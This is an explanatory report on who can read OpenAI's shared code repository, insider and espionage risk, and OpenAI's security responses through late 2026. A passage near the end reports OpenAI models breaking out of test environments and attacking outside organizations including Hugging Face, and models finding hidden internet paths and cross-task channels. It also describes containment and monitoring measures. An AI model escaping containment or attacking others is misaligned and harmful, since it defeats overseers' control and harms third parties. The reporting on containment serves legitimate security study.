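# Employee access to OpenAI's source code and the risk of insider theft and espionage

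## What a shared code repository is and who can read it

In November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone at the company who could open its code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to that person's work (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). With access that wide, a rival company or foreign government trying to steal a technique would only need to reach someone with permission to open the code, or that person's account, rather than the team that invented it.

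A repository contains code files and their revision history, according to GitHub's *About repositories*. Most programmers manage their repositories with Git, a free program that tracks changes, and many companies host them on GitHub, a commercial service that Microsoft owns. Because the history records every change, anyone who can read the repository can normally recover a file even after an engineer deletes it.

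A company can keep each project's code in its own repository or put all of it into a single one, called a monorepo. Engineers like monorepos because someone who changes a shared piece of code can find every program that depends on it and fix them all together. The drawback, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), is that a monorepo does not isolate projects from one another the way separate repositories do.

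OpenAI has a monorepo of this kind. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build the company's programming product Codex, described it in July 2025, after he had left, as "giant" and mostly written in Python. It held libraries by engineers with ten years at Google as well as throwaway notebooks (documents that mix code, results and notes) by researchers who had just finished their doctorates. So product engineering and research experiments shared a store, at least in part. The company was also growing fast. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) puts its headcount at 1,000 when French-Owen arrived and 3,000 when he left just over a year later. These figures give an idea of the scale, though they don't count how many people could open the code.

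### Reading, proposing and merging

Reading a repository, proposing changes to it and merging those changes require separate permissions. Read access lets a person open and copy files. To propose a change, an engineer edits a copy of the code and submits a request, which GitHub calls a pull request, to add the edits to the shared version. Merging adds them to the code that everybody else builds on.

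GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from least to most powerful: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. GitHub recommends Read for people who do not write code and only want to view or discuss a project. But someone with that role can also download the repository, make a linked copy of it (a "fork") and send pull requests from the fork. Merging requires the Write role or higher. Because Read already allows someone to copy the whole repository, the higher roles mostly add the power to change things.

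Companies have good reason to guard merging, since one bad change can break a product or make it insecure. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes several safeguards. An administrator can require approval from a set number of colleagues or from the "code owner", the person or team responsible for the files in question. The administrator can also require that automated tests pass and that someone other than the person who made the latest edit approve it. The strictest setting locks a branch (one version of the code), making it "read-only", so nobody can add to it but everyone who could already read it still can.

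Rules about merging don't prevent copying, which happens earlier. An engineer who joins a project typically starts by cloning the repository with one short command. According to GitHub's *Cloning a repository*, the clone is a full copy of the data on GitHub at that moment, including all versions of every file. The engineer then edits the copy on a laptop, sends a pull request, waits for reviewers and merges. A thief can stop after cloning the repository, and this attracts no particular attention because honest engineers also clone it when they join.

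A company that keeps its monorepo on GitHub cannot let an engineer read some folders and not others. Plumb, who describes OpenAI's monorepo as one on GitHub, notes that permissions there apply to the whole repository, and that the controls on merging "don't limit what the identity can see". Git itself can partition a repository into "namespaces", but its manual warns that these do not reliably stop someone who can read one partition from reading the others. It advises administrators to give read access to a partition only to people who can be trusted with the whole repository, and to keep private data in a separate one. Not all software has this limit, and some companies, including Google, run systems that can restrict access to individual files.

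### What the code contains, and what it does not

An AI company's code covers most of the path from raw data to finished product. Some programs gather text and images, remove duplicates and junk, and set the proportions in which a model sees the rest. Others train the model, and a good deal of effort goes into making training cheaper, for instance by spreading the work better over thousands of chips. Evaluation tools test whether a new model is better than the old one and where it fails. Product code handles features such as logins, payments and the phone app, and much of it would look familiar at any software company.

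The worry is about the research code. According to French-Owen, most ideas for improving a model begin as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger training run. Researchers adjust the mix of data as much as they adjust the core algorithms. If those experiments are stored in a repository, a reader may find both the method that worked and the earlier attempts, which could save a competitor from repeating them. People in the field call unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply "algorithmic secrets". The number of these secrets in OpenAI's monorepo is not public, and the company says that much of its most sensitive work is stored elsewhere.

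Model weights, unlike code, are numbers set by training that determine how an AI model behaves. A company produces them by running its code on enormous amounts of data and computing power. A thief who takes the weights has a working model, provided he can also obtain the software and chips to run it. If he takes only the code, he still has to train a model, so the code's value to him depends heavily on the chips, data and skilled people he already has.

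Model weights are usually stored outside code repositories, partly because they are too big. GitHub blocks files larger than 100 MiB (about 105 million bytes) unless the user stores them through a separate system for large files. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 billion bytes, roughly 1,900 times that limit. A company could get around the limit by splitting the file or using the large-file system, but OpenAI also states that its monorepo contains no weights. Wide read access to the code therefore does not give wide access to the models.

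### Insiders and compromised accounts

Security specialists use the word "insider" for more than traitors. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a guide from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, applies it to anybody who has or once had authorized access to an organization's resources or inside knowledge of them, including employees, contractors, vendors and a repairman with a badge. Insiders may be loyal, careless or hostile. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones, so an engineer who forgets an unlocked laptop on a train, with a clone of the company's monorepo on it, has created an insider threat.

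A compromised account is a legitimate user's account that an outsider controls. The outsider may have stolen a password or found a flaw that lets him log in as someone else. A repository server identifies users by their credentials, so the outsider can open whatever the employee could open, and the server's records show the employee's name.

This makes both problems hard to spot. Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", because everyone under observation is an authorized user. An outsider using a stolen account also looks like an authorized user, at least until he does something the account's real owner never would.

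### Dividing information, limiting accounts, watching and vetting

Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person can open only the parts their work requires. The idea comes from government secrecy. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a grouping of information that serves to "control access to data more finely than with hierarchical security classification alone". Even an officer with the highest clearance cannot open the file on a weapons program he has nothing to do with. Similarly, in a compartmentalized software company, seniority does not entitle a billing engineer to read the training code. OpenAI has long done some of this outside its code. French-Owen mentions several workspaces with different permissions on Slack, an office messaging service, and tighter secrecy around revenue and spending.

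Least privilege is a similar but distinct rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies it to users and to the software processes that act for them. These processes now include coding agents, which are AI systems that search, write and change code with permissions that a person or company gives them. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that an agent that only needs to read code should not be able to write it.

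Least privilege is sound advice, but in a monorepo it still lets the agent read everything. The rule limits what an account may do, but it can't restrict access more finely than the company has divided its material, which is the job of compartmentalization. If a billing engineer needs one folder of a GitHub monorepo, the smallest permission that lets her do her job is permission to read all of it. A company could therefore follow least privilege exactly and still expose its training methods to the billing team.

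Monitoring means recording what accounts do and looking for signs of trouble. It can catch a theft early and deter people who know that the company keeps records, but it does not stop anyone from opening a file unless it is linked to an automatic block. Vetting means checking a person's references, past employers, and perhaps debts or undisclosed ties to a competitor, usually before hiring and sometimes again later. It reduces the chance that a hostile person gets access, without changing how much anyone with access can see.

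### An engineer opens a folder

Suppose an AI company keeps all its code in one GitHub repository, and an engineer named Maya works there on billing. She needs a copy of the repository to do her job, so she clones it to her laptop in her first week. Some months later, she opens a folder in that copy that contains a new training method.

The merge rules have no effect at that moment because Maya has no reason to ask for a merge. If she rewrote a line in the folder and asked to merge it, the change would need approval from the training team, as code owner, which would probably refuse. Lowering her role from Write to Read would stop her from merging her own billing fixes but would still let her open the folder.

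The employee's vetting ended before she had a laptop. It may well have been thorough, and its conclusion about her may have been correct, but it could not have shown that a competitor would make her an offer this spring.

Monitoring offers limited protection here. If Maya had viewed the folder on GitHub's website, the company might have a record of the request. But she is reading her own clone, and opening a file that is already on her laptop sends nothing to the server. Only security software on the laptop could detect it, and it would detect only an employee reading code she has permission to read. An alarm is more likely if she copies the folder to a private drive, but by then she has read it, and the central idea of a training method may be short enough to remember.

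Compartmentalization would have taken effect months earlier. If the training method had been in its own repository, open only to the team that works on it, Maya's clone would never have included the folder. The company could then apply least privilege by giving her account access to only the billing repository. If she needed the training code, say to work out how much computing time to charge a customer for, she would have to ask, and someone on the training team would have to stop work to answer.

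If an outsider takes over Maya's account, the company's vetting of Maya doesn't stop him. In a monorepo, he can clone everything she could. With separate repositories, he can get the billing code, which is still serious for a company that handles payments, but not the training method. Splitting up the code doesn't stop an engineer on the training team from selling the method, because he needs the folder that contains it every day. The company has to rely on having hired well and on noticing what he does with his copy.

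## The November 2026 account and OpenAI's reply

Reuters published its report on November 3, 2026, three weeks after US prosecutors announced charges against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Much of the article, which AsiaOne republished the next day, concerns security complaints that staff had been making to managers and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Only a few sentences cover code access. The sources did not say that every OpenAI employee can read every OpenAI secret, though a quick reader could get that impression.

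Reuters did not name its five sources, describing them as people familiar with OpenAI's practices. That could mean a researcher who still works there or one who left in 2023. The latter may know a lot about how the company used to store its code but have no first-hand knowledge of who can open it today.

### What the sources described

All five people said that some employees had long worried about how widely information circulated inside the company. As the main example, Reuters reported that anyone who could open OpenAI's code could also see the details behind many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to that person's job. Reuters didn't specify how many of the five said this, but it credited the explanation that follows to "the people", so the claim seems to come from all five.

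The claim covers people who could open the code, presumably a smaller group than OpenAI's whole staff. A company of that size employs lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, many of whom would have no use for a GitHub account. The sources did not say whether they had accounts anyway.

The five anonymous people said access was wide because OpenAI stored most of its code in a monorepo. This fits Plumb's point that read permission on GitHub covers a whole repository, so no manager had to decide that billing engineers should see training code. The claim of wide access therefore depends little on the five people's word, though the claims that the monorepo held most of the code and that some of its projects were sensitive do depend on it.

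Reuters added that the monorepo was dense and complicated, which may have put off some attackers in the past, and that AI agents can now search through that much material. In a 2025 passage that Willison quotes, the former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen similarly wrote that OpenAI did not enforce style guides across the company and that the many ways of writing Python had produced "a lot of strange-looking code". A stranger would once have needed days or weeks to find his way around the code. Erik Avakian, a former state security chief, told Plumb that coding agents find the important parts of a codebase much faster than an attacker looking by hand.

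The same is true of an insider from another team. A billing engineer who opened a folder of training code in 2022 might not have understood it, but today she can ask an agent to explain it. Any protection the messy monorepo may have offered was accidental, and it probably offers little now.

The five people also said that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some employees feared that a motivated person could still find crucial information there. Documents can be more useful to a thief than code, because a researcher who writes up an experiment normally explains what she tried and why it worked, while someone reading the code has to work that out. The claim about the documentation is vaguer than the one about the monorepo, because the sources described a worry about what someone could find and did not say that every employee could open every document.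 French-Owen's account of several Slack workspaces with different permissions suggests that at least some of the material on Slack was restricted.

A further complaint, from fewer sources, concerned the internal tools OpenAI uses to test its AI systems. Three sources told Reuters that changes researchers made to these tools did not always go through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) makes the broader claim that nobody regularly reviewed the testing environments themselves. Radar Digital's narrower version is safer to rely on because it gives the number of sources and specifies whose changes were at issue.

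This complaint is about a different weakness. Security reviewers look for mistakes that could let someone in, such as an edit that writes a password into a log or connects a test machine to the internet. Their review doesn't determine which employees can read the code. But the two weaknesses can compound each other. An outsider who takes over a researcher's account through a careless edit to a testing tool can open whatever the researcher could, which is a lot in a company with a wide monorepo.

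### What OpenAI said

Responding to the charge that managers had neglected security, OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. She also said that the company's recent actions "show that programme doing its job". By then OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Neither her reply nor the staffing change addressed which employees could read which code.

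OpenAI also gave Reuters more specific answers. It said that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo leaves out some of its code and the critical details of its models, which it says include the weights.

The statement about weights is the most useful of these because it is definite. OpenAI either keeps model weights in the monorepo or it doesn't, and any of several thousand employees could easily contradict a false statement. "Much of its most sensitive work" is vaguer, because OpenAI did not say how much the rest amounts to or where it is. Some of it may be in the monorepo, and some may not be code at all.

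OpenAI also said that it has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five sources agreed. That agreement carries some weight, since the source was otherwise helping Reuters describe the company's failings. But it is unclear what was restricted. Reuters mentions the restriction directly after discussing research documents on GitHub and Slack, so it may apply mainly to documents. It could equally mean that OpenAI moved some projects out of the monorepo. Reuters did not date the change or list what it covered.

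OpenAI replied that it now reviews the testing tools regularly. The three sources could still have been right about the past.

OpenAI disputed that it had neglected security. But neither the text that AsiaOne carried nor the summaries by Radar Digital and EconoTimes include a denial of the main claim, that a person with access to the monorepo could read the code of projects outside their own work. The company answered by describing what the monorepo leaves out. That emphasis is sensible, since wide access to unimportant code would do little harm, and it also suggests that OpenAI did not object to the description of how access to the monorepo worked.

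### Earlier descriptions of the monorepo

Two accounts of the monorepo came out before the Reuters report. French-Owen's is the earlier one and the only one with a named author. He worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and published his recollections the following month (Shibu, 2025, *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*). His account therefore describes the company about a year and a half before the Reuters report, and he had no stake in the later argument.

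French-Owen, who worked on a product, Codex, told readers that in the monorepo "you will encounter" throwaway notebooks by researchers with new doctorates. This wording suggests he had come across such notebooks himself. If a product engineer could open researchers' experiments in the ordinary course of his job, then at least some research code was readable across teams in 2024 and 2025, as the five sources said. However, he was not writing about security, and his passages on the code did not say who had permission to open it.

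This doesn't establish that anything he saw was secret. A throwaway notebook may hold a failed idea or a chart for a meeting. French-Owen also mentioned a growing set of services in the programming language Rust and a few in Go for jobs such as relaying network traffic, and much of the code dealt with chat messages and conversations. Those parts would interest a competitor less than a better way to train a model. His account is stronger evidence that the monorepo mixed projects than that the mixture included sensitive ones.

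In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal published a story that bears on that second claim. It reported that a group of outside security researchers had reached the monorepo that July through an employee's account. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the story, whose sources said that the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* (张), a Chinese account of the same story, adds that these secrets are key to making the company's models faster and more efficient, and that the sources said the monorepo holds no weights.

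The Journal's sources and OpenAI agree about the weights, but the Journal's sources go further than the five people who talked to Reuters in describing how sensitive the code is. "Sensitive projects" might mean an unannounced product or a deal with a government, whereas algorithmic secrets are what a rival lab or a foreign government would most want. The Journal's sources are also anonymous, and some of them could be the same people who spoke to Reuters a few weeks later, so the two reports can't be treated as fully independent.

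### Whether the two sides contradict each other

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has 100 projects, 20 of them highly sensitive, and keeps 15 of those 20 in separate repositories and everything else in the monorepo. An engineer with access to the monorepo can then read the code of 85 projects, five of them highly sensitive. The sources are right that she can see many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to her work, and OpenAI is right that much of its most sensitive work is kept outside the monorepo.

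Both statements would still be right if OpenAI kept 19 of the 20 highly sensitive projects apart, leaving one the engineer could read, or if it kept only 11 apart, leaving nine. An outsider would want to know how much was exposed, but can learn very little about that from the fact that the statements are compatible.

The same holds for the amount of code in the monorepo. The sources said that it held most of OpenAI's code, and OpenAI said that it does not hold all of it. Both statements would be true whether the share was 60% or 95%.

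An outside report that predates the Reuters one supports OpenAI's statement that it kept some work separate. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July of that year that the company had walled off code and data between teams for certain major projects, including o1, a model developed in 2024. French-Owen was at OpenAI for part of that time. The company seems to have run a widely readable monorepo alongside some tightly closed projects, rather than moving everything from open to closed on a particular date.

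OpenAI told Reuters that the monorepo lacks the critical details of its models, but the Journal's sources said that it holds the company's algorithmic secrets. These statements are harder to reconcile. OpenAI may have moved the secrets out between July, when the researchers got in, and November, or either the Journal's sources or OpenAI may have exaggerated.

More likely, they were talking about different things. A method that lets any model run on fewer chips is a valuable algorithmic secret, but it isn't a detail of a particular model, as its weights, size and exact mix of training data are. 张's remark that the secrets concern speed and efficiency fits this reading. If it is correct, OpenAI's statement was accurate but left out the part of the monorepo that a competitor might care about most.

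### Past and present

The sources' claims are nearly all in the past tense, while OpenAI's statements are in the present tense. The sources said that people with access to the code could see other projects, that OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, and that it had not done regular security reviews. OpenAI says that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, that it now reviews its tools, and that the monorepo does not contain weights.

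Verb tense alone can't show whether the sources described an old problem and OpenAI described the solution, because reporters routinely put what a source tells them into the past tense. A person who says "OpenAI stores most of its code in a monorepo" may be reported as saying that OpenAI *stored* it there. However, Reuters left OpenAI's own statements in the present tense, so it didn't apply that habit to everyone.

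The claim about research documents most clearly describes an earlier practice, since Reuters wrote "in the past" and then reported that the company has restricted access. The complaint about testing tools also seems to describe an earlier practice, because OpenAI says it now reviews them. The evidence is mixed for the main claim, about reading code across projects. The monorepo still existed, since outsiders reached it in July 2026 and OpenAI spoke of it in the present tense four months later. If it was still on GitHub in November, everyone with permission to read it could still read all of it. But the number of people with that permission, or the number of sensitive projects inside, may have changed.

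### Which divisions were missing

According to the sources, OpenAI did not restrict read access by project within its monorepo, so a member of one team who had permission to open it could also read the code other teams kept there.

The sources did not say that other divisions were missing. The phrase "who could access its code" implies that some employees could not. The sources did not claim that an engineer could alter another team's work, which GitHub's merge rules can prevent. Nor did they say that the separate repositories were open to everyone, or that employees at large could copy model weights.

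The missing division matters little between two teams that build neighboring parts of the ChatGPT app, since they have little to hide from each other and good reason to read each other's code. It matters more between a team that handles payments and a team that has found a cheaper way to train models. Avakian told Plumb that if two pieces of code have "genuinely different security or trust boundaries", keeping them in one monorepo may add risk for no good reason. By that standard, the complaint about OpenAI holds only if its monorepo contained projects with such different boundaries. The five sources and the Journal's sources say that it did, and French-Owen's notebooks are weak evidence for the same conclusion.

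The accounts are less precise about the research documents. The sources complained that people could find too much, which could mean that whole categories of documents were open to all staff, or only that people discussed secret work in Slack channels with too many members. The testing tools lacked a check on changes, which dividing the code would not have fixed.

### What remains unpublished

The Reuters report does not show that anyone used this access to steal code or that it led to a leak. Radar Digital makes the same point and adds that nobody has shown that the practices the sources criticized led to the recording-device incident. According to the court filing that Reuters cites, the engineer in that case used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' travel and meetings. This use of insider access is worrying, but it does not involve the monorepo.

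The absence of a known theft is only mildly reassuring, given how hard a theft of this kind is to notice.

The seriousness of the exposure depends partly on how many people had access, and OpenAI has not published that figure. The company had about 3,000 employees in mid-2025, which is a rough upper limit for that date, excluding contractors. The true number could be much lower. A foreign intelligence service can approach anyone with access or try to break into their account, so if 2,000 engineers can read a secret rather than 300, it has far more chances to find one who is unhappy, in debt or careless with a password.

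Neither Reuters' sources nor the Journal's named any project that the engineers could read, and OpenAI did not say which of its projects are in separate repositories. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the monorepo ever contained the methods behind the company's current models, or only older and less valuable ones. It is also not public whether the wide access has ended or, if so, when. If OpenAI restricted access in September 2026 rather than in 2024, engineers could have cloned two more years of research, and they would still have had their copies after the restriction.

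OpenAI also has not said whether it logged which employees opened or copied which parts of the monorepo, or how long it kept any such logs. After the intrusion of July 2026, the company said that its review of GitHub had found only "limited" reads of information about private repositories and of code changes, as 张 recounts. This hints that it kept some logs, since it could hardly have reached that conclusion without records of what the compromised account had opened. It is not known whether OpenAI has similar records for its own engineers going back to the years when the sources say access was widest.

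## How OpenAI restricted access before and after the report

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed upcoming technology, and took details of how the company designed its AI. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the break-in the following year, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*.

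OpenAI thought it unnecessary to disclose the break-in because the hacker had stolen no data about users or partners, and it believed he was acting alone, without ties to a foreign power. He did not reach the systems that stored the code for its GPT models, so stricter permissions on code would have made no difference. He could read what employees had written to each other about their designs. The people who spoke to Reuters in 2026 had a similar worry about research documents on GitHub and Slack.

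Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, described staff complaints that began before the break-in. Some employees argued that OpenAI's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about its technology fairly easily. Some who raised this with top leaders came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, warned in a memo that the intelligence services of adversaries such as China might be able to get into the company's systems. OpenAI later dismissed him. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the dismissal was unrelated to the memo.

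In her statement, she did not say whether the memo was right. The 2023 break-in gives the memo some support, even if OpenAI is right that one person got into an internal system without a government's help, because a foreign intelligence service could presumably do the same.

### Controls on the research computers

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes how the company protected the supercomputers on which it trains its models. According to the paper, a central part of the system is AccessManager, a service that handles employees' requests for access. An employee searches for the resource she needs, and an OpenAI model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests a role that would give her access to it. The suggestion is meant to steer her toward a specific role rather than a broad one that would also open many other resources. Her request then goes to the approvers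 named in OpenAI's policy. Access to the storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires after a set period unless she renews it.

Expiring access helps because people change jobs and companies often forget to remove their old permissions. An engineer who worked on a training run in March and then joined another team would lose access to the weights automatically, so an outsider who took over her account in September couldn't use it to reach them.

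OpenAI also let computers in the research environment connect only to approved internet destinations, so a thief who got hold of the weights there could not simply upload them to his own server. The company had both an outside consultancy and its own staff try to break in. It kept the details of its detection systems secret, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging those systems.

These controls protect weights better than they protect code. OpenAI listed algorithmic secrets among the things it wanted to keep safe, but the multiple approvals it described for read access applied to sensitive resources such as weight storage, and it did not mention the monorepo. For code, it described requiring several people to approve merges into the version that runs the infrastructure, which, like other merge rules, does not prevent copying.

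AccessManager's policies could be strict or flexible, depending on the resource. OpenAI could therefore have run the service as it described, with a strict policy for weights and a loose one for the monorepo. That would explain why the company could be so definite about weights in 2026 while five people complained about code. OpenAI also wrote that research sometimes made it "vital to allow exceptions", with other safeguards to compensate, but did not say how many exceptions it allowed.

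### Information tenting

At about the same time, OpenAI began to limit what its employees could learn about each other's projects, the Financial Times reported in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says the changes started quietly in the summer of 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled OpenAI's.

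The practice was known as "information tenting". Each sensitive project had a tent, and an employee had to be inside it to learn about the work. The best-documented example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. Only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces, and they first had to make sure that the colleagues around them were in the same tent, according to Design & Reuse's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a broader version of the rule, under which employees could access only the projects they were specifically cleared for.

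The early tents seem to have been crude. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. An engineer needed for one small task would apparently have learned all of a project's secrets, and a colleague outside the project could not learn even the part that affected her own work. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the same person said that OpenAI later began to give more people access to the things they needed without giving them access to other things. This is closer to full compartmentalization because it divides information within projects as well as between them.

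OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms in its San Francisco office, kept much of its proprietary technology on computers cut off from the internet, and vetted staff more closely. It hired Dane Stuckey, formerly of the data company Palantir, as its chief information security officer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined its board.

The restrictions are a poor match for what OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing, which was distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Distillation requires access to the finished product but not the source code, so limiting employees' access to o1's development would not have prevented it. OpenAI said that the changes were not a response to any one incident, but a source close to its security team said that the DeepSeek episode made the company "much more rigorous". This could simply mean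 that the episode alarmed executives into taking every kind of theft more seriously.

### How tenting fits the 2026 account

OpenAI restricted who could talk about o1 in the office. Sixteen months after the tenting story, however, Reuters' sources described a company where any engineer could read the details of other teams' sensitive work. These accounts seem to conflict, but there are a few ways to reconcile them.

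Any of the sources who left before the summer of 2024 may have been describing OpenAI before tenting began. That may explain the complaint about research documents, which Reuters placed in the past. It explains the monorepo less well, because French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI for most of the first year of tenting, described a monorepo that still held researchers' notebooks. Outsiders reached the monorepo in July 2026, and The Wall Street Journal's sources said that it contained algorithmic secrets. If the Journal's sources were right, the monorepo still held valuable research two years after the restrictions began.

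Tenting may also have mostly restricted conversation. The concrete rules that people described covered who could discuss o1, and where. SiliconANGLE wrote that the practice was "effectively walling off code, data and even conversations", but this was its own summary of the Financial Times story. McKay and The Decoder, working from the same story, gave only limits on discussion as examples of the o1 restrictions. SiliconANGLE's sentence is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI moved o1's code.

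A rule that covered only talk would have been odd, because an employee forbidden to ask about Strawberry could have searched for it in the monorepo. OpenAI also described separate repositories to Reuters, so by November 2026, at least, some projects had barriers around their code.

Tenting probably covered only a few projects. SiliconANGLE wrote of "key initiatives", and Design & Reuse described top-tier research projects that only a small circle could open. OpenAI's own claim applies only to much of its most sensitive work. If so, sensitive work that was important but not well known enough to be tented would have stayed in the monorepo.

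OpenAI could have hidden o1 from most of its engineers while leaving some of the methods behind its models in code they could all read. Access to a new model is easier to restrict because a limited team builds it and the work has a clear beginning and end. It is harder to restrict access to a technique that makes every model cheaper to train or run, because many teams need to use it.

The evidence for this reading is only moderate, since nobody has published a list of the tents or said how many there were. The other two readings could also be true, because some tents may have restricted only what employees could discuss, and some of Reuters' sources may have left before any tents existed.

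### Warnings and flaws in 2026

OpenAI received more warnings in 2026, though most of what is known about them concerns the testing of AI models. Two employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a September 29 New York Times story carried in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organizations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face.

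In a shorter passage of the Times story, independent security researchers said they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and other flaws that would have let them see the company's internal code and users' chats. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. The Straits Times (2026), which also ran the story, added an AI-generated summary in which OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

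If the researchers' account is accurate, an outsider in 2026 could read what employees wrote to each other, as the hacker had in 2023. Security may still have improved in between, because OpenAI had grown enormously and had far more systems in which to make mistakes. But the account suggests that tents and fingerprint scanners had done little to protect the ordinary tools employees use to talk to each other.

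### Finding and fixing flaws

Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. One of Reuters' sources said he did so in August 2026, and two said he had recently taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems.

OpenAI gave a slightly different figure, saying that 25% of its *product* engineers took part in its previous security sprint, an intensive effort to find and fix weaknesses, EconoTimes reported. The two statements probably describe the same thing, although product engineers build features and production engineers usually keep systems running. If so, "reassigned" may make the change sound more permanent than it was, because engineers normally return to their old work after a sprint.

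OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint of this kind, in which the company declared an internal "code red" and brought together more than 250 people to examine over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI then began turning the effort into a continuous process that it calls a Defense Factory.

The process relies heavily on AI agents, which first map the company's systems and search the code for possible flaws. They then try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the system to check that an attacker could exploit it. In OpenAI's early runs, the agents reproduced 19.5% of the findings, and 37% were duplicates. The agents match each real flaw to the team responsible, then write and test a fix. People review the important changes before they go live.

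This work is useful, but it addresses a different problem from the one the five sources described. A flaw lets someone do what the company never meant to allow, whereas a billing engineer who reads another team's training code in a monorepo is using a permission the company gave her. An agent looking for flaws could examine that permission and find that it works correctly.

Fixing flaws makes it harder for an outsider to take over an employee's account, but one who succeeds can still open just as much as before the sprint.

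The Defense Factory also increases the number of readers of OpenAI's source code by giving agents access to it. OpenAI considers it an advantage for defenders that they can give agents direct access to their code, which agents generally need to find flaws. An outsider who gained control of such an agent might be able to read a great deal of the code. OpenAI seems aware of this danger, since its design includes access controls and monitoring for the agents.

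On November 2, the day before the Reuters story, OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will work with OpenAI's teams and use its models to look for weaknesses. The company had not said when the sprint would begin. It also promised larger bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. The top reward, for exceptional critical flaws, rises to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Larger bounties give someone who has found a way into OpenAI's systems more reason to report it, though a foreign government could presumably offer more.

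On November 6 OpenAI announced that it would also work with Hacktron, the group that had reached its monorepo in July through an employee's account. Hacktron will test whether OpenAI's systems stay secure when they connect to other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). A company can secure its own login page and still let someone in through a service it trusts. But this partnership, too, deals with how people get into OpenAI's systems and doesn't address how much an employee's account can read.

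### Containing models

OpenAI also restricted its AI models in these months. After the Hugging Face attack, it added emergency safeguards and for a time would not say when its largest reinforcement-learning run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company had since strengthened the environments in which it trains and tests its most advanced models, including by keeping them offline and using other models to look for ways out. Those models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

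Isolating a model to contain it can also hinder a human thief. An employee who works in a training environment with no internet connection will find it harder to send the model's weights to a competitor. Isolation does little to protect code that the employee has already cloned to a laptop.

OpenAI published a broader account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18, two weeks after the Reuters story. It covers sandboxing models during research, monitoring the models that employees use, and protecting against misuse by customers. These controls apply to models or their users and do not change what an engineer's GitHub account can access.

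### Narrowing what employees can open

The measures that do divide access are mostly older or undated. AccessManager existed by June 2024, and tenting began that summer. The undated restrictions that OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources mentioned, such as the separate repositories, could date from any time between the summer of 2024 and the autumn of 2026.

Sottiaux's initiative might include further access restrictions. Reuters' sources described it only as an effort to secure internal systems, which could mean fixing flaws, narrowing permissions or both. A company has reasons not to publicize narrower permissions. Announcing that most engineers can no longer open a certain repository would reveal to spies which one to target and confirm that those engineers could open it before.

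OpenAI has also advertised for a manager to run its identity and access platform, the software that determines who can open what. The undated advertisement, *Engineering Manager Identity and Access Platform*, calls for experience with systems where least privilege (giving people only the access they need) and auditability (keeping records that can be checked later) are essential. This suggests that OpenAI wants to develop its access controls, but it doesn't show that any particular control is in place.

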